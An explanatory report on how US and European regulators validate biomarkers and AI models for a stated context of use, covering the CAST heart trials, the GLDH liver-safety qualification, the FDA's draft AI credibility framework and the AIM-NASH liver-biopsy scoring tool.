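# Context of use: validating biomarkers, AI models and AI evaluations for a stated purpose

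## Why a biomarker is accepted only for a stated use

A biomarker is a measured characteristic that indicates a normal biological process, a disease process, or a response to an exposure or treatment. Examples include blood pressure and kidney volume measured on a scan. Drug developers use biomarkers to pick patients for trials, choose doses and watch for toxicity. Sometimes they use one in place of an outcome, such as a stroke, that would take years to observe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold, accepts a biomarker only for a stated context of use (COU). The COU states how people will use the biomarker and for what decision, and the FDA judges the evidence against that statement. In January 2025 the agency extended the term, defined in different words, to AI models whose outputs support decisions about drugs.

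### The definitions

In the spring of 2015, a joint council of leaders from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made common terms for biomarkers and trial endpoints a priority. Much of the vocabulary comes from the glossary that followed, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), the first part of which appeared in January 2016. It sorts biomarkers into seven categories: susceptibility/risk, diagnostic, monitoring, prognostic, predictive, response and safety. A prognostic biomarker identifies how likely a clinical event is in people who already have a disease. A predictive biomarker identifies people more likely than others to be helped or harmed by a particular treatment, and a safety biomarker indicates toxicity. None of the seven types measures how a patient feels, functions or survives.

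The group distinguishes two kinds of validation. Analytical validation establishes that a test has acceptable accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity under a specified technical protocol, which may cover specimen collection and storage. The group adds that this "is not validation of the item's usefulness". Clinical validation establishes that the test acceptably identifies, measures or predicts the medical concept of interest. A test could measure a protein well enough to pass analytical validation even if the protein had no bearing on the disease.

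A biomarker is judged fit-for-purpose when its level of validation is enough for the proposed use. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines qualification as the conclusion, reached through a formal regulatory process, that developers and reviewers can rely on the biomarker to have a specific interpretation and application within "the stated context of use".

Both definitions therefore include the use. Validation means acceptable performance for an "intended purpose", and qualification holds only within a stated COU. The group states that fitness for a non-regulatory use, or for one regulatory purpose, does not establish fitness for another. An Institute of Medicine committee had already gone further in 2010, in the National Academies' *The Biomarker Evaluation Process*. The committee knew of no evaluation that would hold for any purpose, though some people had supported the idea, and it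 did not expect ever to see one.

One reason is that the reliability of a positive result depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. A hypothetical diagnostic test catches 95% of people with a disease and correctly clears 95% of people without it. Among 10,000 patients in a specialist clinic where half have the disease, it returns 4,750 true positives and 250 false ones, so a positive result is right 95% of the time. Among 10,000 apparently healthy people, 1% of whom have the disease, it returns 95 true positives and 495 false ones, so a positive result is right about 16% of the time. A laboratory that checked only the assay would miss this difference, because it comes entirely from the population.

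### One measurement, two uses

A worse problem is treating a measurement that predicts an outcome as a substitute for that outcome. The standard example is a pair of heart trials.

After a heart attack, many patients have ventricular premature beats, which are extra beats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. Having more than ten an hour is a strong predictor of sudden death, according to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group. The count is therefore useful as a prognostic biomarker. Some drugs suppressed the beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect that they would prevent some of the deaths.

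The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It began enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centers, with a target of 4,400 patients, according to the registry record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients had to have at least six premature beats an hour and no more than mild symptoms from them. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the beats subsided. Of the 2,309 patients who entered this phase by the end of March 1989, 1,727 had their arrhythmia suppressed. Only those patients went on to the double-blind comparison, which randomly assigned them to the active drug or a placebo.

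The result is hard to dismiss because every patient in the comparison had already shown the hoped-for change in the biomarker during that first phase. If suppressing the beats saved lives, the benefit should have appeared in this group.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave the deaths after an average of ten months. Among patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 of 730 had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. Their final count, in the abstract reproduced in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo:

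| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Noncardiac causes | 3 | 5 |

Nonlethal events such as fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. A trial that counted only these events, or only the premature beats, would have missed the harm. The investigators could not identify the mechanism that caused the extra deaths.

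A successor trial, CAST-II, continued to test moricizine, which did no better. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports that the trial enrolled 1,325 patients and was stopped early because of excess mortality in the first 14 days of treatment. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. By the end of the long-term phase, there had been 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance and shows no sign of a benefit.

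These results did not refute premature beats as a predictor of death, and CAST itself used the count to decide who could enter. The count failed as a surrogate endpoint, which is a measure used in a trial in place of how patients feel, function or survive. To be a predictor, the count only has to be higher in patients who are more likely to die. To be a surrogate endpoint, it needs evidence that when a treatment changes the count, deaths change with it, because a drug can act on the heart in several ways at once, only one of which affects the count. The FDA-NIH group therefore treats correlation across individuals as necessary but not sufficient for a surrogate endpoint.

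### Reading a COU statement

FDA's *Context of Use* recommends a short context of use (COU) statement in the form "[BEST biomarker category] to [drug development use]", with one COU for each qualification effort. The drug development use can name a patient population, a stage of disease or a phase of drug development. These statements can be narrow, and one of the agency's samples covers a safety biomarker for acute drug-induced damage to the kidney tubules "in male rats".

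FDA's current instructions to applicants, *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* (2026), offer a longer template for the context-of-use statement, with slots for the target population and the type of study, and limit the statement to 500 characters. Applicants should also supply a decision tree that shows any cut-off values. The program does not cover uses in ordinary patient care that have no link to drug development.

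One example is glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), an enzyme measured in blood serum. The FDA qualified it on November 12, 2025, in a letter to the Critical Path Institute, a nonprofit in Arizona. The COU in FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) is three sentences long, and almost every phrase limits how GLDH may be used.

- "A safety biomarker" is the BEST category. It ties the enzyme to the detection of harm, so a company could not cite the letter as grounds for saying that its drug works.
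- "In clinical trials" leaves out routine care.
- The participants are people "with elevated serum transaminases due to muscle injury or degeneration". Transaminases are the enzymes doctors usually check for signs of liver damage, but injured muscle releases them too. In a trial for a muscle-wasting disease, a high reading is therefore ambiguous, and this is the gap GLDH fills.
- "When Drug Induced Liver Injury is being considered" fixes the occasion. Somebody already suspects that the drug is hurting the liver and needs to tell that apart from the muscle disease.
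- "In conjunction with standard hepatic injury monitoring biomarkers" means that GLDH joins the usual panel, including bilirubin and the transaminases themselves, and replaces none of it.
- The last sentence records that nobody has studied GLDH in patients with pre-existing liver disease. That is a gap in the evidence more than a prohibition, though a sponsor whose trial enrolls such patients gets no support from the letter.

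The letter does not give a cut-off value, and the FDA refers readers to its public database for such details. The letter also does not cover people whose transaminases are high for reasons other than muscle damage, so a sponsor who wanted to use GLDH in these people would have to provide its own evidence.

### How the evidence requirement rises

The Critical Path Institute got its letter through a process that Congress wrote into law in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA had run a voluntary version since 2007. The U.S. Code's *Qualification of drug development tools* (2016) sets out three submissions and ties qualification to "a proposed context of use" from the first step.

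The requestor begins with a letter of intent, which sets out the drug development need, the COU, how laboratories or clinics measure the biomarker, and the evidence so far. If the FDA accepts the letter, the requestor submits a qualification plan describing the remaining studies. If the FDA accepts the plan, the requestor carries out the studies and submits a full qualification package. The agency bases its decision on this package. The wording of the COU can change as data and FDA advice come in, but the agency still wants a COU at the outset because it determines what kind of information the later stages need.

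The FDA's main statement on how much evidence is enough is its 2018 guidance document, *Biomarker Qualification*, which remains a draft. RAPS's *Biomarker Qualification*, a news report from the regulatory affairs society, lists what the draft asks requestors to consider: the need, the context of use, the benefits if the agency qualifies the biomarker, and the risks. The amount of evidence required depends mostly on the benefits and risks.

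A sponsor may use a prognostic biomarker for enrichment, which means filling a trial with patients likely to suffer the event the drug should prevent. If the biomarker is uninformative, too few events occur, the trial lacks statistical power, and a drug that works may appear not to. The sponsor then loses money, and patients lose a treatment that would have helped them. But because investigators still count the real events in both arms, a poor enrichment marker is much less likely to make a lethal drug look helpful than to hide a drug's benefit.

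A surrogate endpoint removes that safeguard, because the trial no longer has to wait for the real events. If the surrogate misleads, the FDA may approve a drug that does nothing, or one like encainide, and doctors will prescribe it. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group therefore grade surrogates by their clinical evidence:

| Level | Evidence behind it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Still under evaluation | Nothing yet as a basis for approval |
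| Reasonably likely | Strong mechanistic or epidemiologic rationale, but too little clinical data | Accelerated approval, with confirmatory trials required afterwards |
| Validated | Clear mechanism and strong clinical data, in most cases from several randomized trials | Approval without further studies of the clinical benefit |

Even at the top level, a biomarker is validated only for a particular benefit. A reduction in hemoglobin A1c, a measure of blood sugar, is a validated surrogate for fewer microvascular complications of diabetes, a much narrower claim than better health in diabetics. Regulators have made exceptions to the requirement for randomized trials when the biomarker lies directly in the disease pathway or is the disease itself. In hepatitis C, absence of the virus 12 weeks after treatment counts as validated based on many observational studies.

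The middle level is a deliberate risk, taken for patients with serious diseases and few options. The Institute of Medicine committee reviewed the record for cancer drugs, where tumor response and similar measures often serve as the surrogate. Of the accelerated approvals granted from 1992 to 2004, only about a quarter had become regular approvals by the time of its report, and all of the drugs were still on the market. A drug that never gets regular approval may still work, but patients and doctors do not know whether it does.

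### The record, and the complaints about it

The FDA has qualified few biomarkers. The newest study, published in October 2025 by the advocacy organization Friends of Cancer Research, covers every project in the agency's databases as of July 1, 2025. According to the organization's summary, *The Biomarker Qualification Program*, the FDA had accepted 61 of 99 listed projects and qualified eight biomarkers. All eight had gone through review before the three-stage process existed. Almost half of the accepted projects had not moved past the letter of intent, and only five of the 61 aimed to qualify a surrogate endpoint.

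Reviews ran well over the FDA's targets. The agency took a median of six months to review a letter of intent, against a target of three, and the median was 13.4 months among projects accepted since it set those targets in 2020. Qualification plans took a median of 14 months to review, against a target of six. The final stage has a ten-month target, but the FDA took more than 23 months to decide on the GLDH package, which it received on December 2, 2023. The longest wait in the study was for requestors to develop a qualification plan, which took a median of 31 months, and 47 months for surrogate endpoints. Faster review alone would not remove most of that wait.

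The FDA qualified three more biomarkers in November and December 2025, its first since 2018, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*. They included GLDH and an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. That brought the total to 11, of which five are safety biomarkers and one is a surrogate endpoint. The total was still 11 at the end of July 2026, according to Singh Deo (2026), in *FDA Updates DDT Metrics*.

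Critics blame the program's design as well as its speed. *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), from a working group convened by Friends of Cancer Research, argues that a sponsor may spend years and end up with a COU that does not match what it needed. There is no clear route for widening a COU later. Sponsors are also unsure whether the FDA's review divisions will rely on a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence, especially when a proposed use is near the edge of the COU. Whoever pays for the studies also benefits others who did not pay, because the evidence becomes broadly available. Many of the group's members came from drug companies and one came from the Critical Path Institute, so they have an interest in an easier process, but they also have experience with the existing one.

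A narrow qualification still seems useful, because anyone whose trial fits the COU can rely on it. FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Process* states that a qualified tool "may be used for the COU by any person in drug or biologics development". A company with a new muscular dystrophy drug can therefore use GLDH without proving again that it works, provided its trial fits the COU statement. The narrow wording helps make this possible, since other companies can safely reuse a conclusion only if they can tell where it stops applying. But qualification does little for a sponsor whose trial falls just outside the COU, and if the review divisions ask for new evidence even within it, as some sponsors fear, the main benefit of qualification shrinks for everyone.

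Regulators also accept biomarkers that are not counted in the 11. Reductions in LDL cholesterol, blood pressure and the amount of HIV in the blood have all supported drug approvals as surrogate endpoints, but the qualified list contains only one surrogate endpoint. Most sponsors can make the case for a biomarker within their own drug application, which is often faster and keeps their data private, but the acceptance generally applies only to that drug. The white paper recommends that the two routes share evidence. It also recommends that Congress create tiers of qualification, so that a biomarker could earn limited recognition early and more as the data accumulate. It would keep the stated use but calls for a clearer way to extend it.

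## How the FDA's draft guidance assesses an AI model for a stated use

AI models, like most biomarkers, usually reach the FDA as part of one company's application for one drug. Companies use them to predict how the body will process a drug, to replace some animal studies or to sort reports of side effects. The agency's drug center received more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), proposes a common method for judging such models.

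The draft applies when a model produces information that supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The decision may be the FDA's, such as an approval, or a company's under FDA rules, such as releasing a batch. The draft covers animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and the period after approval. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes internal work, such as allocating resources or writing a submission, that does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. Scope depends on how the output is used, so a company could use one language model both to polish the prose of its application, which is out of scope, and to process side-effect reports, which is in scope.

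The draft guidance has little legal force. Its pages carry the words "Draft — Not for Implementation", and even a final version would only make recommendations. Companies could use another approach that satisfies the law, but they have a practical reason to follow the FDA's method because the agency reviews their applications.

The FDA was still working on the final version in June 2026, when agency official Anindita Saha told a conference that staff were going through more than 1,400 comments (Eglovitch, 2026, in *DIA*). A timeline in Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* also lists the document as "still pending finalization", and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Turnover at the agency may delay it further. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the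 chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had both left, though the acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. The final version may also have a different title, because federal agencies now write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order (FDA, 2026, web page on the technology).

### Where the terms come from

The draft shares the term "context of use" with biomarker qualification, but its first three steps come from engineering. In a footnote, the FDA credits V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for assessing the credibility of computer models of medical devices. The FDA took the question of interest, the context of use and model risk from this standard, which engineers wrote for physics-based models, such as simulations of the stress on an implant. *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025),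 by the law firm Covington, also traces the approach to the agency's work on devices. The FDA also drew on more than 800 comments about two discussion papers from 2023 and on its own reviews of AI submissions, according to its Federal Register notice for the draft (2025).

The draft also defines context of use (COU) differently. The BEST glossary's definition covers both how people will use a tool and the purpose in drug development. The draft defines COU as the "specific role and scope" of a model that helps to answer a question of interest. The question of interest covers the decision, and the COU describes the model's part in answering that question, including whether other evidence will also count. The GLDH letter similarly tied the enzyme to the standard liver tests. In the draft, separating the decision from the model's part in it also lets the FDA rate each one separately.

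Any company can rely on a qualified biomarker within its COU, whereas credibility normally concerns one model in one company's program. The FDA defines credibility as trust, established by evidence, in a model's performance for a particular COU. For an AI tool that others can reuse, the draft refers developers to the qualification programs. AIM-NASH, the tool for scoring liver biopsies, took this route.

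### Rating the risk

The assessment has seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the COU.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility for that COU.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the COU.

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation in a clinic for 24 hours after a dose. Some participants turned out to be at low risk. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and lab values, so that it can send low-risk participants home after the dose.

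Drug B is an injectable drug in multidose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. The manufacturer will also measure the volume directly in a representative sample from each batch.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which participants are at low risk and do not need inpatient monitoring? | Do the vials meet the fill-volume specifications? |
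| Model's role | Sort participants into low and high risk | Detect deviations in volume from images |
| Model's scope | Decides alone who goes home | Works alongside the measured sample |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High: a participant could have the reaction at home, without proper treatment | High: a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

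Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the question were answered wrongly. The FDA wants companies to consider both the severity of the harm and its probability. Because model risk combines influence and consequence, it depends on how the model is used, and the same software could be high risk in one trial and low risk in another.

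According to a footnote, companies should rate decision consequence without considering the COU, "irrespective of how modeling is used". Suppose the company behind Drug A had a doctor independently assess each participant before discharge. A participant sent home by mistake would be in as much danger as before, so the consequence would stay high. But the model would have less influence on the decision, so the model risk could fall. Rewriting the COU can lower the risk only by reducing the model's influence. To lower the consequence, the company would have to change the decision itself, for example by sending low-risk participants to a hotel beside the hospital, with a nurse on duty, instead of home.

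The rule seems sensible, since it stops a company from arguing that a decision is harmless because its model is good. But it makes the assessment depend heavily on the influence rating, and the rating for Drug B is open to question. Suppose 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled, and the manufacturer measures a sample of 50. The sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of the 10, though it would almost certainly reveal a fault that underfilled the whole batch. Detecting stray underfilled vials therefore depends almost entirely on the camera. A manufacturer could reasonably rate the model's influence low for batch-wide faults and high for stray vials, but the FDA's example gives a single rating.

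### From the plan to a verdict

In step 4 the company writes a credibility assessment plan. It describes the model's inputs, outputs and architecture, explains why the developers chose that approach, and sets out where the development data came from and how people labeled them. If the developers started from a pre-trained model, the company should also specify the data used to train it. The FDA may want only minimal information about a low-risk model, but everything the draft guidance lists and more about a high-risk one.

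The company also has to plan how it will test the finished model. The test data should be independent of the development data, for example by coming from a different clinical trial or health care system. They should also fit the context of use, since a model may do worse on patients who differ from those in its training data. Every performance estimate needs a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together, because a doctor who often overrides correct warnings could make the pair less safe than expected from the model's score alone.

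As with the hypothetical diagnostic test, what a model's result means depends on how common the event is among the people tested. An invented case based on Drug A shows this for the participants a model clears, who go home. The model flags 96% of the people who would have the reaction (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who would not (its specificity).

| Among 1,000 participants | 50 would react | 200 would react |
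|---|---|---|
| Would react, and the model keeps them in | 48 | 192 |
| Would react, but the model sends them home | 2 | 8 |
| Would not react, and the model sends them home | 760 | 640 |
| Would not react, but the model keeps them in | 190 | 160 |
| Reactions among those sent home | 2 of 762 (0.26%) | 8 of 648 (1.2%) |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both columns, but a participant sent home in the second trial is nearly five times as likely to have the reaction at home as one in the first. The second trial might use a higher dose or enroll sicker patients.

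The confidence interval for the sensitivity also matters. If the 96% figure came from a test set in which only 50 people had the reaction and the model caught 48 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to more than 99%. At 86%, the model would miss 7 of the 50 people in the first trial who would have the reaction, and 0.9% of the participants sent home would have it, more than three times the original estimate. Even a large test set gives a wide interval if few people in it had the reaction.

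After carrying out the plan, the company writes a report on the results and on any deviations from the plan. It may submit the report to the FDA or keep it on file for inspectors, depending on what the two have agreed. If the company or the agency then finds the evidence too weak for the model risk, the draft lists five options:

- Add other kinds of evidence, which reduces the model's influence.
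- Test more rigorously, or add development data.
- Introduce controls that reduce the risk.
- Change the modeling approach.
- Treat the model as inadequate, and reject or revise the COU.

In the hypothetical case, the company could add a doctor's assessment, give participants a monitor to wear at home, or restrict the COU to patients like those in the first trial. Restricting the COU would narrow the claim to what the existing evidence supports, without changing the software. The GLDH letter is similarly limited to people whose high readings come from muscle disease.

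For many uses the assessment can stop there, because the model analyzes a fixed set of data once. But a model in a factory keeps running, and new glass or different lighting could make Drug B's camera less accurate even if its COU stayed the same. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to keep measuring performance, decide in advance what will trigger a retest, and repeat parts of the assessment after a significant change. Manufacturers should report changes that affect the model's performance, as the regulations require. They can also propose in their marketing application how they will handle future changes, and the FDA may agree that some of them need no submission beforehand.

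### What the draft leaves to judgment

The draft has no numerical thresholds. The FDA says high-risk models should meet stricter performance criteria than low-risk ones, but it does not say how strict, or define where low risk ends and medium risk begins. The two examples stop at step 3 because, in the agency's view, the right evidence depends on details of each program that a hypothetical case cannot capture. A company with a model like Drug A's can therefore see that the risk is high, but the draft does not show how many reactions its test set should contain or how many misses would be too many.

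In its notice, the FDA asked for comments on how well the framework fits industry's experience and whether companies have enough ways to consult the agency. More than 100 comments had come in by the time of an early news report, Regulatory Focus' *Stakeholders seek clarity*. Commenters wanted clearer terminology, more explanation of the risk assessment, and guidance on when and how to approach the FDA. (The figure of 1,400 that Saha gave later may count individual points within letters, or comments that arrived after the report.)

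The request about risk assessment concerns the most consequential part of the method, because the rating determines how much evidence a company needs. The company proposes the rating, and a low one saves it work. The FDA acknowledges that the rating takes "subject matter expertise and judgment" on both sides, and it strongly encourages companies to discuss it before they run their tests, when a disagreement is easier to settle. That discussion is less likely for models that process side-effect reports after approval, because companies generally keep the paperwork in their own files. The agency might first see the risk rating during an inspection, after the model has been in use for years. In the notice, the FDA asked whether this area needs its own guidance.

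There is a good case for leaving out universal thresholds. If every model like Drug A's had to reach 95% sensitivity, the invented model would pass in both trials, even though the danger to the people sent home differs greatly between them. A limit on reactions among those people would distinguish the two trials. But the right limit depends on how fast the reaction can kill and whether an ambulance would arrive in time, and it would not apply to a camera that inspects vials. The lack of a complete example is harder to defend. The FDA could have carried the Drug A example through to step 7 with made-up numbers, which would have shown companies how its reviewers reason without binding anyone to the result.

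### The same term in international documents

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. The fourth principle in FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) calls for a "well-defined context of use", which covers the technology's role and scope and the reason for using it. Other principles base the amount of validation on the context of use and the model risk, and call for testing the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. The document is very short and does not explain how to rate risk or how much evidence is enough.

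The M15 guideline covers computer models that draw on clinical and other data to inform drug development, including AI and machine learning methods. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common technical standards. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) defines context of use as the "role and scope" of the models that help to answer the question of interest, almost the same definition as in the FDA's draft. It also credits V&V 40. According to Regulatory Focus' *ICH adopts M15 guideline*, the framework was already in the version that ICH released for comment in November 2024, two months before the FDA published its draft on AI.

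M15 handles some of the open points differently. Companies have to rate influence, consequence and risk as low, medium or high and justify each rating in a standard table. They should also set the technical criteria for judging the model in advance. When the ratings for influence and consequence differ, the EMA text allows whichever factor matters more to determine the risk rating. A case like Drug B, with low influence and high consequence, could therefore be rated high risk under M15, while the FDA's draft rates it medium. M15 also adds a rating for "model impact", which is how far the proposed approach departs from what regulators normally expect.

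M15 took effect in the European Union on July 23, 2026, and the FDA has adopted it as final guidance in the United States (FDA, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development*). A company that uses machine learning to predict the right dose of a drug can therefore already work from a final document built on these terms. M15 probably doesn't apply to a camera like Drug B's, because it covers evidence for drug development, not inspection on a production line.

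## The first AI tool qualified by drug regulators

AIM-NASH was the first AI tool qualified by a drug regulator. PathAI, a company in Boston, built it to score liver biopsies in trials for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, called NASH until 2023), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The European regulator qualified it first, as Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025) reported on March 20, 2025. On December 8, the FDA (2025) announced that it had also qualified the tool, its first qualification of an AI drug development tool. PathAI (2025), which now calls the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist, took it through the FDA's biomarker program.

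### Why trials wanted help with scoring

Pathologists grade four features of a liver biopsy. Steatosis (fat) and lobular inflammation each get 0 to 3 points, and ballooning (swelling of damaged liver cells) gets 0 to 2. These three add up to the NAFLD activity score, or NAS. Fibrosis (scarring) is graded separately, from 0 (none) to 4 (cirrhosis). Some of the boundaries between grades are loose. For example, the scoring table that PathAI sent to the FDA gives one point for "few" ballooned cells and two for "many".

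Trials use the scores to select patients and to judge whether the drug works. A typical late-stage trial admits patients with a NAS of at least 4 and fibrosis at stage 2 or 3. About a year later, a second biopsy shows whether the steatohepatitis has resolved or the fibrosis has dropped by a stage, without the other getting worse. A one-point difference in a score can therefore change whether a patient is admitted or whether the drug appears to have worked.

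Pathologists often differ by at least that much. In the data behind EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), pairs of pathologists gave the same score 70% of the time for steatosis, 62% for fibrosis, 56% for ballooning and 45% for inflammation. When two pathologists read the biopsies from a phase 2 trial of the drug resmetirom, one found that 56% of treated patients had improved by two or more NAS points, and the other found 42%. Trials usually have several experts read each biopsy, which takes time.

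### From image to score

A laboratory scans two differently stained slides from each biopsy. Image-recognition networks then label each pixel as fat, inflammation, ballooned cells, scar tissue or another tissue feature, or as an artifact to ignore. PathAI trained the networks on 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists. The pathologist can view the labels as a colored overlay on the slide.

A second set of models, called graph neural networks, turns these labels into the four scores. These models can take account of where the labeled regions lie in relation to each other. PathAI trained them on scores from 10 liver pathologists. Because some pathologists score higher than others, the models learned a separate bias for each one and leave it out when they score a new slide. This removes individual biases but would not remove a bias that all 10 shared.

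### How the COU changed

PathAI began with a much bigger claim. Its May 2020 letter of intent to the FDA described the tool as "a surrogate endpoint biomarker" for measuring response to treatment. By the time it applied to the EMA, it was proposing a monitoring biomarker that would aid the pathologist. The agency asked PathAI to justify the statement and suggest a revision, and the two settled on a different text:

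| | First proposed to the EMA | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Monitoring biomarker, used as an adjunct | Tool that determines a disease activity biomarker |
| Reader | "The pathologist" | A single central pathologist |
| Reader's task | Not specified | Check the sample and look for other findings, then accept or reject each score |
| Trials | Phase 2 and 3 | Phase 2 and 3 |
| Use | Screening and follow-up | Enrollment, and primary or secondary outcomes based on histology |
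| Patients | Any NAS, fibrosis stages 0 to 4 | Patients in MASH trials, with no range stated |
| Scanner | Not specified | Aperio AT2 |

The new description separates the software from the biomarker, which is the score. It specifies the Aperio scanner because PathAI had validated only that scanner model. In a study of 159 cases, pathologists agreed with a reference diagnosis about equally well whether they read the glass slides or the Aperio images. A company with another scanner has no such evidence to rely on.

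Other changes made the claim more ambitious. The phrase "a single central pathologist" allows one pathologist using the tool to replace a panel of three, and the mention of primary outcomes allows the scores to decide whether a trial succeeds. The EMA excluded one outcome, progression to cirrhosis, which trials use as a final endpoint, because PathAI had not designed its studies to confirm the tool's performance for that outcome.

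The workflow also limits the pathologist's power to reject a score. A pathologist whose score is within one point of the tool's accepts the tool's score. The slide goes to a second pathologist only if the scores differ by two points, and if the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's score stands.

In its announcement, the FDA describes the use more loosely. The tool helps pathologists assess disease activity in MASH trials, and they are "fully responsible for final interpretation". The announcement does not mention a trial phase, a scanner or the number of readers. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* describes the use as enrollment and endpoint assessment in phase 2 and 3 trials "for accelerated approval", a phrase missing from the European statement. If the FDA's COU has the same limit, the American qualification is narrower than the European one, since it would not cover endpoints meant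 to support regular approval.

### Testing the algorithm alone

In its main tests, PathAI measured how closely the tool's scores matched a consensus of pathologists. The statistic was the linearly weighted kappa, which works out as:

kappa = 1 − (average difference between the two sets of scores ÷ average difference expected by chance)

Suppose two sets of fibrosis scores differ by 0.4 stages on average, and chance alone would produce a difference of 1.2. Kappa is then 1 − 0.4/1.2, or 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A two-stage error counts twice as much as a one-stage error. The difference expected by chance depends on the mix of patients, so kappas from different groups of biopsies are hard to compare.

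PathAI only had to show that the tool was non-inferior to pathologists, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. In the two main validation studies, that margin was 0.1, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa had to lie above −0.1. PathAI justified this partly by noting that pairs of its own experts differed by about that much, and the EMA accepted the margin.

The first test used a held-out set of 250 cases from two sources that PathAI had not used in training, and three pathologists supplied the consensus. The analytical validation then used 607 samples from three other trials. Two pathologists scored each sample and a third broke ties, while at least three others read the slides individually for comparison.

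| Kappa | Held-out: tool vs consensus | Held-out: pathologists vs each other | Analytical: tool vs consensus | Analytical: individual pathologists vs consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Ballooning | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Fibrosis | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The held-out comparison probably overstates the tool's performance, because the tool was compared with a consensus while the pathologists were compared with each other. A consensus varies less than any one reader, so it is easier to agree with. The analytical study is fairer because it compares both the tool and the pathologists with the same consensus. There, the tool was clearly better on ballooning and non-inferior on the rest, though only narrowly on steatosis, where the lower bound of the confidence interval was −0.095.

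The tool was also consistent. When a laboratory scanned the same slides on three different days, the scores matched 93% to 96% of the time. Across three sites with different operators and separate Aperio AT2 scanners, they matched 85% to 91% of the time. PathAI had hoped to show that the rate between sites was above 85% for all four features, but managed it only for ballooning. Pairs of pathologists agreed far less often on every feature.

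PathAI tested the overlays separately. Three pathologists judged 160 small image frames for each feature. The lower confidence limit of the success rate for correctly marking a feature had to exceed 85%. Ballooning missed this target, with a success rate of 87% and a lower limit of 83%. One pathologist had counted cells as ballooned that neither the others nor the model recognized. The EMA concluded that the study had formally failed but accepted the overlays because a pathologist would also read the slide.

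### Testing the tool with a pathologist

The clinical validation tested the full workflow on 1,501 cases from three trials, some of which were also in the analytical study. Six pathologists worked with the tool and eight others read slides without it. The consensus again came from two pathologists and a tiebreaker.

| Kappa with consensus | Individual pathologists | Pathologist with tool | Difference (95% CI) | Tool alone |
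|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | 0.675 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | 0.636 |

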